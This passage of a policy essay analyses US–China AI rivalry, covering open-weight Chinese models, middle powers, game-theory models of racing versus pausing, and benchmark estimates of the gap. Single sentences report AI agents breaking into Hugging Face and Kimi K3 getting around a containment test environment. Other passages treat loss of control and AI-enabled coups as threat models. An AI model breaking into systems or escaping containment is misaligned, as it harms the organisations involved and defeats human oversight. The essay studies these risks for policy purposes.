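It is harder to say how far this effort has succeeded. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* claims that China now firmly holds the initiative in its own AI development. Its evidence is the size of a Shanghai chip district that accounts for about a fifth of the national industry, but size does not show how good the chips are. Mint names the American ban on advanced chips as one big reason Chinese laboratories are still behind.

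Chinese companies have also published many of their best models as open weights, so anyone can download the trained models and run them on their own machines. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese commentary on AI and world order, Zhou (2026) gives three examples from the summer of 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent comparison. Zhou says these models cost a fraction as much to use as comparable closed American ones, in some cases less than a tenth.

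Open release suits a company that is behind, because it wins users who would otherwise have little reason to leave the leader. Those users are also harder to cut off, because a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer or any government decides. When Anthropic disabled its best models in June, foreign customers could do nothing. American companies have found open models useful too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion, because the more tightly restricted American models had proved less helpful.

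But nobody can recall a model after others have downloaded it, and users can modify it with little oversight. In August, Kimi K3 got around the test environment that Britain's AI Security Institute had built to contain it. If China later agreed to limit dangerous capabilities, it could stop new releases but could do little about models already downloaded. Releasing models openly helps protect China against controls, but it could also make some mutual limits harder to enforce.

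China is seeking partners through both practical help and diplomacy. In July it launched a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, and it promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026) in the state magazine Beijing Review. That averages only 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world. Xi has also proposed an open-source AI community with a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of large developing economies.

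China may gain more in diplomacy than it gives in aid. Xi wants the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI, and Chinese proposals there will do better if many governments already use Chinese models. Trump made this easier in November, when he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his word for AI in general. China can present itself as the champion of shared rules without having accepted any that would slow its companies.

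### States that cannot reach the frontier

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that American organisations produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three. By May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance and China 15 per cent, which left about 10 per cent for everyone else. Segal thinks the middle powers will never catch up if frontier models keep needing huge resources and begin to improve themselves.

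These states can align with a leader, build what they can at home, control something that AI developers need, or act together. Most do several of these at once.

Britain has tried to host an ally's computing power. OpenAI planned a project in north-east England with between 8,000 and 31,000 AI chips, but paused it in April 2026. Zhou attributes the pause to industrial electricity prices about four times those in America and to waits of three to eight years for a grid connection. Alignment with the United States offered Britain the prospect of computing power without the cost of developing a frontier model, but an American company decided whether the project went ahead. In return, Britain can offer the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which tests models from both leading countries. That expertise is useful to governments that cannot build such models themselves.

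India has put more emphasis on domestic capacity. Its government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.25 billion at the time, for computing power, data, start-ups, training and safety. American private investment in AI that year was more than 80 times as much. A programme of this size cannot fund frontier development, but it can support models for Indian languages and public services, and train people to adapt models built elsewhere. This capacity gives India some protection if a foreign supplier withdraws.

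France can offer AI developers a large and fairly steady supply of nuclear power, and the Gulf states can offer abundant energy and capital. Zhou cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the world's datacentres will use 26 per cent more power in 2026 than in 2025. But developers can find power in many countries, so France could use its supply to attract datacentres but could hardly coerce anyone by withholding it. The Netherlands is in a stronger position because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Controlling a step in the supply chain gives a small state influence, but it also gives larger states a reason to pressure it. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure.

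The European Union has pooled resources in a €20 billion fund for very large AI datacentres. Zhou points out that Europe still gets 60 per cent of its AI chips from Nvidia, which means much of the fund may go towards hardware that Washington controls. He adds that Europe is using Chinese open models alongside others to reduce its dependence on American suppliers. Zhou has an obvious interest in promoting Chinese models, but a government that can switch suppliers is still in a better position to refuse unreasonable terms.

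Britain, France, India and the Gulf states are far behind in AI and may stay there, but none of them is threatening to sabotage American or Chinese projects. That counts against the strong claim that no rational state accepts permanent inferiority. Britain and France are American allies, so they have less to fear from an American lead. Both countries, like India, also have nuclear weapons, which makes it dangerous to threaten their survival. The Gulf states have no nuclear weapons, but they have long relied on American protection and already know the drawbacks of depending on it.

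The evidence is limited because no leading state has yet used frontier AI to threaten another state's survival. These countries have accepted being behind while the consequences are mostly commercial, and they might act differently if a leading state became more demanding. Segal warns that technology companies could also cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

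Competition between the United States and China improves the terms for everyone else, because each wants customers and partners. In September, for example, The Straits Times reported that Singapore was considering an invitation to join a China-led AI bloc. A middle power would therefore have less leverage if either country won outright. It might welcome a limit that prevented this, but would have reason to object if the two countries enforced the limit by deciding who else could buy chips. India already favours flexible rules over strict international ones, partly so that it can adapt them to its own needs.

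## The case that mutual limits serve each state's own interest

A government may want a limit on AI purely for its own safety. People who want to race to build superintelligence assume it could defeat any army. If so, it could also defeat the army of the state that built it, should that state lose control of it. A state that hurries to build it therefore endangers itself, and both leading states might be safer if neither did. Whether they would agree to stop depends on how bad each thinks a loss of control would be and how confident each is that the other would stop too.

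### How the case for racing turns against itself

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions driving states to race for advanced AI also imply that a race risks war, loss of control and concentrated power. Those assumptions are that advanced AI would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally. A decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

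War is a risk because a rival that understands what superintelligence could do has reason to attack a US project before it is complete. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid this, but none helps much. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to either. It might try to hide the project, but the enormous datacentres and heavy electricity use would be hard to conceal. Or China might not attack because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be very close and neither side could spare time for safety.

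Rendall and colleagues add that a race could cause an unplanned war. Military AI would give leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a weak nuclear state that was losing ground might let a machine decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A race would also worsen tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if advanced AI would give a state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be both worse and more likely. A system able to defeat every other army could defeat its owner's too. A lead that large probably requires extremely fast progress, perhaps because AI is improving itself, which would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general.

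Their third danger is domestic. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of its country, which would make a coup much easier. The United States could therefore lose its democracy in a race meant to protect democracy from China. This may not worry the people who make the decision, since a president or party leader who expects to control the system might see the extra power as a benefit.

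The argument applies only to someone who holds both assumptions. A person who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy can want the United States to keep a general technological lead without wanting a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman do not dispute that position.

### The trust dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma

A race could be bad for everyone and still be unavoidable. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects any arms control agreement on superintelligence to be "extremely unstable" because the reward for breaking it would be so great. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as an example of the view it disputes. Katzke and Futerman also dispute this view and think the two countries face a trust dilemma, also called a Stag Hunt.

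The first table uses Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Raising the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 12 turns this into a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
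|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| United States races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in Jervis's version of these games, a state that expects its rival to race should race too. If it expects the rival to hold back, it should race in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing yields 12 and holding back yields 10, but hold back in the trust dilemma, where racing yields 2 and holding back yields 10.

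In the trust dilemma, a state does better on average by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman infer that checks on compliance need not be perfect. But the threshold depends on how much better mutual restraint is than a race. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, holding back would be the better choice only if the state thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

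Another example from the same paper shows how a sensible government could still decide to race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it, which the United States considers as bad as losing control. It will build, because that is the smaller risk. An agreement that cut the chance of China building to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, even though the technology would be just as dangerous.

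The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. Katzke and Futerman's argument applies even to governments that would not make Compton's choice, as long as they expect restraint to make their own survival more likely.

### A model of when a pause pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a paper that has not yet been through peer review, calculate when each game applies. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a state that raced gets to superintelligence first, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for both. If a state that paused gets there first, there is none. A pause in this model is temporary, so one of the two still builds superintelligence in the end. The outcome depends on four quantities:

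- The capability gap, Δ, is zero when the states are equal and grows with the leader's advantage.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, uses the same scale. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states.
- The uncertainty, σ, measures how far chance can outweigh the capability gap.

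If both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when they are equal. A state that races while its rival pauses improves its chances, because caution takes time. Let B = 0.15/σ stand for this boost, and let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both choose the same policy. A state whose rival pauses will pause too if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))Q − 1

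It will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)Q − 1

Depending on which conditions hold, both states race, both pause, only the follower races, or they are in a trust game, where each will pause if it expects the other to. The table applies the formulas to four cases.

| Case | Both race | Trust game | Only the follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
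| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | Below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | Never | Above 5.91 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | Below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | Never | Above 2.16 |
| Leader 88% likely to win, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to reach. More uncertainty does too, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances by less. The last row shows how fear of permanent inferiority can block a limit. If both states pause, the follower has only a 12 per cent chance of winning, so it keeps racing at values of C that would persuade the leader to stop.

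A clear lead can either prevent a pause or ensure one. At C = 3, equal states would both pause if they trusted each other, but a follower this far behind would race. At C = 5, equal states still need trust to pause, but the unequal pair would pause without it. The leader fears an accident enough to pause whatever the follower does, and the follower would rather pause than take the risk of racing alone.

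### A simplified case

In a simplified version of Roussel and colleagues' model, the states are equal and a state that races alone is sure to win, whereas in the original, with σ = 0.1, it wins about 82 per cent of the time. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so pausing with the rival is better once C exceeds about 2.33. If W is 0.7, the loser keeps 0.3, a mutual pause is worth 0.65, and the threshold falls to about 1.33.

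If r is the risk of catastrophe from racing, the general condition is C > W/(2r) − 1. The threshold depends heavily on r. With W = 1, it is 9 at a 5 per cent risk, 2.33 at 15 per cent and 0.67 at 30 per cent. Roussel and colleagues take their 15 per cent from surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster. But those researchers were predicting how AI would turn out, not estimating how much danger a race would add.

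The model also assumes that pausing removes the risk completely. If a mutual pause still left a 5 per cent risk, the threshold would rise to 3.75. On the other hand, the model leaves out war. If racing alone brought a 10 per cent chance of a war as bad as losing control, the threshold would fall from 2.33 to about 1.13.

If the rival races anyway, a state that pauses is sure to lose and still faces the risk of catastrophe. With W = 1, it can expect −0.15C if it pauses and 0.425 − 0.15C if it races too. Racing is better by 0.425 however large C is, because pausing alone does not reduce the risk of catastrophe. A government that greatly feared superintelligence could therefore still race because it expected its rival to.

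The next table gives the probability that a state must assign to its rival pausing before it should pause itself.

| Cost of catastrophe | Winner takes everything (W = 1) | Loser keeps 0.3 (W = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| C = 3 | 81% | 54% |
| C = 5 | 52% | 35% |
| C = 10 | 27% | 19% |

A state therefore needs to be more certain that its rival will pause the more it would lose by coming second, and less certain the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be. Whether W is close to 1 matters a great deal, and strategists disagree about it.

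### What each state has if neither races

Katzke and Futerman think restraint is attractive even to a state that regards subjugation as no better than extinction. In Roussel and colleagues' model, such a state has C = 0 when W = 1, and it races. The conclusions differ partly because restraint means something different in each paper. In the model, when two equal states pause, each still has an even chance of finishing second. Katzke and Futerman mean an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence.

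A state that cares only about survival has nothing to gain from winning a race to build advanced AI. If it values survival at 1 and both subjugation and extinction at 0, an outcome where nobody builds is worth 1. Racing alone, with victory certain, is worth 0.85, because there is still a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The state therefore prefers an agreement, however bad it thinks second place would be. But a state that wants to dominate others, or is unhappy with its present position, would gain more from winning and might take the risk.

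The model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also assumes that nothing changes if neither side builds. If a catastrophe is d times as bad as winning is good, a state prefers a mutual pause to racing alone when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + d). This threshold is 50 per cent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad. The formula does not include the harm of losing to the rival, because a state that races alone cannot lose to it.

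Losing matters once a state doubts that its rival will keep its promise. Hunter Ash, a commentator whom the post quotes and disagrees with, points out that a country under nuclear attack can still fire back, but a country that discovers its rival has secretly switched on a superintelligence cannot respond by starting to build its own. This is a good reason to demand strong assurances before signing an agreement, but not to break one that the other side is keeping.

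The terms of the limit also matter. On the earlier scale, where a safe win is worth 1 and subjugation 0, a state that values a mutual limit at 0.9, because it is secure and fairly content, would prefer the limit to racing alone even if C were zero. A follower that values the limit at only 0.2, because it would stay far behind, would prefer it only if C exceeded about 4.33. Negotiators could therefore win over a reluctant follower by offering it better terms, even if they could not make it more afraid of AI.

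### Models that are less hopeful about limits

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which each team chooses how much care to take, and a team that takes less is more likely to finish first. Adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can make disaster more likely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A pause by the United States and China alone would not stop projects in other countries, though few of them could afford to compete at the frontier today.

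*Racing to the precipice* finds, surprisingly, that danger increases when teams know more about each other. A team that discovers it is slightly behind may take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. This complicates the case for openness as a way to build trust. Ideally, inspections would show whether a rival was keeping its promise without revealing how close it was to winning.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, have two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost k. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

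(0.5 − x)(A − B) > k

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left side is 2, so a cost above 2 would make normal development by both countries stable. But acceleration by both would be stable too, so they would still need to trust each other. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will continue to favour acceleration until countries share an understanding of the risks and have ways to coordinate. In their model, a country never holds back against a rival that accelerates, however high the cost. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a very high cost can make a country hold back, because a cautious state that happens to win prevents the catastrophe.

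Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which AI earns money before AGI arrives. The chance of a long race helps cooperation if careful development earns more than acceleration, and hurts it if acceleration earns more. In the example above, suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and a country that accelerates alone earns 0.5 more per round than when both are careful. If each country had to choose one policy for the whole race, the shared cost would have to exceed 6.5, instead of 2, for both to stay careful. Commercial profit could therefore undermine a limit even between governments that feared AGI. They could do better by making their restraint depend on each other's conduct, but only if they could detect cheating.

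Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also published by RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and new "wonder weapons" make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds shared dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI. His model gives less reason for hope than Katzke and Futerman's argument, but in each, shared danger is what could make a limit attractive.

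Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that developing AGI faster could improve strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues accept that AGI might make crises safer by giving leaders better information and judgement, but they fear that a race would produce AGI before anyone could control it.

### Would leaders reason this way?

A government that does not believe in the danger has no reason to make sacrifices to guard against it. In the simplified case with W = 1, leaders who put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent would prefer a mutual pause only if C exceeded 49. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI, and Chinese officials mostly expect regulation to contain the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. They note that this disbelief would make a preventive war less likely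 but would also lead governments to underestimate the danger of AI escaping control.

Other leaders may believe the risk is real and accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way about China might accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. In the model's simplified case, they would race unless the risk of catastrophe was above 50 per cent. That result follows from their preferences and does not imply that they are irrational. Someone who wanted a limit would have to change those preferences or persuade them that second place would be bearable.

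The two governments may also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose W = 1, and C is 5 for one state and 1 for the other. The less worried state gets 0.70 from racing alone and 0.5 from a mutual pause, so it races. The more worried state knows this and races too. The first state's lower concern about the danger therefore leaves it with 0.275 instead of the 0.5 it would have got from a mutual pause. In both Roussel's and Abraham's models, the two states assess the risk in the same way, which makes agreement look easier than it probably is.

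A country's decisions also depend on its internal politics. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party also has to think about the next election, which may lead it to choose policies that harm the country in the long run. A pause would have immediate, obvious costs for companies and investors, while its main benefit would be that a disaster didn't happen.

In a trust dilemma, false beliefs about a rival can cause a race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence and argue that American talk of a race could push it into one. Even the American record is inconsistent, since a government determined to win above all else would hardly have loosened controls on H200 chip sales to China. If neither country is yet fully committed to a race, each has more reason to believe the other might stop.

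### Is fear of losing control growing?

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful, which would make a pause more likely. They first cite expert and public opinion. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. By October 2025, 64 per cent of Americans polled by the Future of Life Institute opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe.

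These figures are weak evidence about governments. The polls asked different questions, so they cannot establish a trend, and they did not measure opinion in China. People can also tell a pollster they are worried without caring enough to change their vote. Signatories of an open letter are self-selected, and the company heads who warned of extinction went on building more powerful models. Each company may have continued because it expected the others to, as the trust dilemma predicts, but in that case the signatures do not show that anyone will stop. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and conducted the 2025 poll.

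Governments' actions are better evidence. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, and the AI safety institutes that followed. But none of these measures required anyone to slow down, so they show that governments thought the risk worth studying, not that they would give up an advantage to reduce it. American policy then changed direction. According to Rendall and colleagues, when the Trump administration dismissed recently hired staff in early 2025, it dismissed most of the federal employees working on AI, including those working on safety.

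The American security practitioners surveyed in 2026 are closer to the people who would decide. Their median estimate of the risk that AI would escape human control was more than twice the 15 per cent in Roussel and colleagues' model. But AI could escape control without causing a catastrophe, and the practitioners were not asked how much military advantage they would give up to prevent a catastrophe.

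Governments could reduce the danger without agreeing to pause if they shared solutions to the alignment problem. Rendall and colleagues recommend this because no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Safer AI would also make a race less dangerous, which would weaken the case for a pause. But if two equal states were racing with W = 1 and C = 5, and shared research cut the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 5 per cent, each would get about two-thirds of the benefit of a mutual pause without having to trust the other to stop.

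## Whether a lead would last and decide anything

A lead in AI makes a follower permanently inferior only if the follower cannot catch up and the leader can turn the lead into power. Many writers doubt both conditions. If they are right, governments have less reason to race, and less to fear from a limit that leaves them a few months behind.

### Why a lead might not last

Graylin, an Asia Society fellow who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that AI development has no finish line. In his view, AGI would keep changing and competitors would copy it, unlike a weapon that a country either has or lacks. Even the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

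Software also spreads more easily than most weapons. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. Abiri concludes that governments that drop safety rules to move faster give up lasting protection for an advantage that disappears within months.

Using a technology widely may also matter more than inventing it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies make a country powerful when they spread through many industries. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but by Ding's account the United States gained more because it had enough ordinary engineers to use new machine tools across its economy. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Ding compares building AGI to a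 sprint and spreading it through the economy to a marathon that begins where the sprint ends.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that advances in AI take a long time to spread. Researchers may improve a method in weeks, but companies then have to build products around it and people have to change how they work. When factories replaced steam power with electricity, the owners gained little until they had rearranged whole buildings around the new motors, which took decades. Hospitals and armies have to adopt new methods more slowly still, because their mistakes can kill people.

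However, rivals have much less to copy when a company keeps its best model to itself. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a dispute over whether rivals will imitate breakthroughs quickly or find catching up increasingly slow and expensive. The comparison with nuclear weapons also has a weakness, because AI, unlike a bomb, could help design its successor.

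### How months could become years

If AI takes over AI research, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Let E be all the research effort so far and A the quality of AI software, with A = E^r. If AI does all the research, E grows at a rate proportional to A. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Each doubling of A takes 13 per cent less time than the one before when r = 1.25, and 19 per cent more when r = 0.8. Researchers have estimated r for several kinds of software, and some estimates are above 1 while others are below it. The formula leaves out the chips that AI researchers need for experiments.

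Suppose automation makes the leader's research s times as fast. A follower seven months behind continues at the old pace until it automates too. In those seven months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 7s months without automation.

| Speed-up of the leader's research | Leader's advantage when the follower automates | Minimum share of research work that AI must take over |
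|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14 months of ordinary progress | 50% |
| 3.4 times | 2 years | 71% |
| 8.6 times | 5 years | 88% |
| 10 times | Nearly 6 years | 90% |
| 17 times | 10 years | 94% |

The last column assumes that AI does its share instantly. If people and slow experiments still accounted for 30 per cent of the original work, research could be at most about 3.3 times as fast.

Even an advantage of ten years' progress need not be permanent. A follower that automates its research seven months later and speeds up just as much will reach every later level seven months after the leader. The leader's systems will be far better, but the follower will still be only seven months behind. To make its lead permanent, the leader must either use those seven months to stop the follower or keep the follower's research slower than its own.

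A shortage of computing power could slow the follower's research and make its delay grow. If too few chips held the follower to half the leader's pace after both had automated their research, it would reach the level the leader had attained after 17 months of automated research two years later than the leader did, and the delay would keep growing. At 90 per cent of the leader's pace, the delay would take almost 13 years to reach two years.

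### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. American models have led it since 2023, and through 2025 Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap depends partly on when one measures it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in March 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3 passed it four months later with 145.3. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 146.8 in April, and three leading Chinese models released between September and December still scored about 145.

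The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI (2026), the US government centre that evaluates frontier models, found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of two months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, even unintentionally, much more easily than for one they have never seen. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report.

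*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that outside companies sometimes host open models badly, which makes the models look worse than they are. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro itself and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, objects that both CAISI and Epoch give models only simple tools, whereas developers train them to use more elaborate ones.

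Some commentators give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3 per cent, while *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6 per cent. These percentages are differences in test scores and do not translate directly into months. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index, based on a ranking in which people choose between two models' answers. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing how good any model was. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means people would choose the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Abiri cites an earlier edition of the same index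 for his drop from 9 to 2 per cent, so it cannot show how many months a lead lasts.

Graylin put the gap at two to three months in the spring of 2026, without explaining how he measured it. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief gives the same figure, but it shares so much of Graylin's other evidence that it is hardly independent support. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), shows how one could get a smaller figure. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July, it was about a month and a half behind on an index that gives 58 per cent of its weight to agents and short coding problems, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index.

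The gap also varies by skill. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* describes a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. On 41 tasks, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading American models did so on 20 of them. Hacking is the skill that has alarmed governments most, so the security gap may be larger there than the overall gap.

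Epoch AI separately found that since January 2026 open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, though the finding doesn't measure China's lag directly. If all the leading open models in that period were Chinese, China's average lag on the same index was at most four months, because China's best model is at least as good as its best open one.

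| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results for the same model | About 2 months |
| Graylin, method not given, spring 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Epoch AI, open and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Epoch's index, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

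The better-documented comparisons in 2026 therefore suggest a gap of about four to eight months. But they all measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A government that fears permanent inferiority needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 estimated that a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview would take 11 months, arriving in March 2027, with plausible dates from late December 2026 to June 2027. In December 2026, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still predicted a Chinese equivalent "within months".

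The real gap may also be larger than public releases suggest. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Chinese companies may hold models back as well, and nobody outside them knows for how long.

### What chip controls and copying do to the gap

Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for training as Chinese ones. That alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but Chinese developers make up roughly half of that gap by distilling American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly puts the American lead at six to seven months now, and at 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow closely behind American ones. It attributes the difference to "drafting", which includes distillation, using methods that American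 companies have already proven, reading their research and stealing their secrets.

A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so on the institute's estimate each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the American lead, or 1.6 months if copying recovers half of it. If the same relationship held for much larger advantages, a two-year lead would require almost 170 times China's computing power with no copying, and about 28,000 times as much if copying still recovered half the lead. Chip controls can therefore add months to a lead, but they are unlikely to make it permanent unless research has also become self-reinforcing.

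Export controls may be having some effect. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could widen to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Graylin objects that the gap has narrowed while Washington has tightened its controls. But it might have narrowed more without them. He accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment have held Chinese manufacturers back in the short term, but says they have also pushed China to develop alternatives faster, although these are still one or two generations behind.

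Some of the shortage is Beijing's own choice. Graylin notes that after Washington allowed sales of the H200 chip, the Chinese government required companies to get its approval before buying any. By the spring of 2026, Nvidia had apparently sold none to China. Chinese companies may have obtained other chips indirectly. Heffernan reports accusations that Moonshot used distillation and trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

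### Is AI research already reinforcing itself?

Amodei believed by September 2026 that it was. Anthropic had already expressed concern in June that its models might be approaching unmanageable levels of self-improvement, according to *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check such claims, but they can look for two expected effects: AI systems doing longer pieces of research work, and the leading companies pulling away from the rest.

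Scaling01 reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months, where length is the time a person would take. If that continued for two or three years, AI could do software work that takes people months or years. But running experiments, judging results and choosing what to study next are different skills from programming.

The evidence that the leaders are pulling away is mixed. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic has been gaining 25 points a year on Epoch's index, faster than any other company in the comparison. China's Z.ai has gained 16.2 a year, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. If self-reinforcing research were already widening the American lead, OpenAI should not be improving more slowly than Z.ai. Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1 without Mythos, whose score scaling01 had to infer from Anthropic's own version of the index. Epoch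 AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that open models had fallen slightly further behind closed ones since October 2025, which could be an early sign of divergence or an effect of release timing.

The follower can use AI for research too. Kimi K3 matched the best American model on a test of writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster. A leader gains less from such tools when its rival has similar ones, though the leader can still run more copies on more chips.

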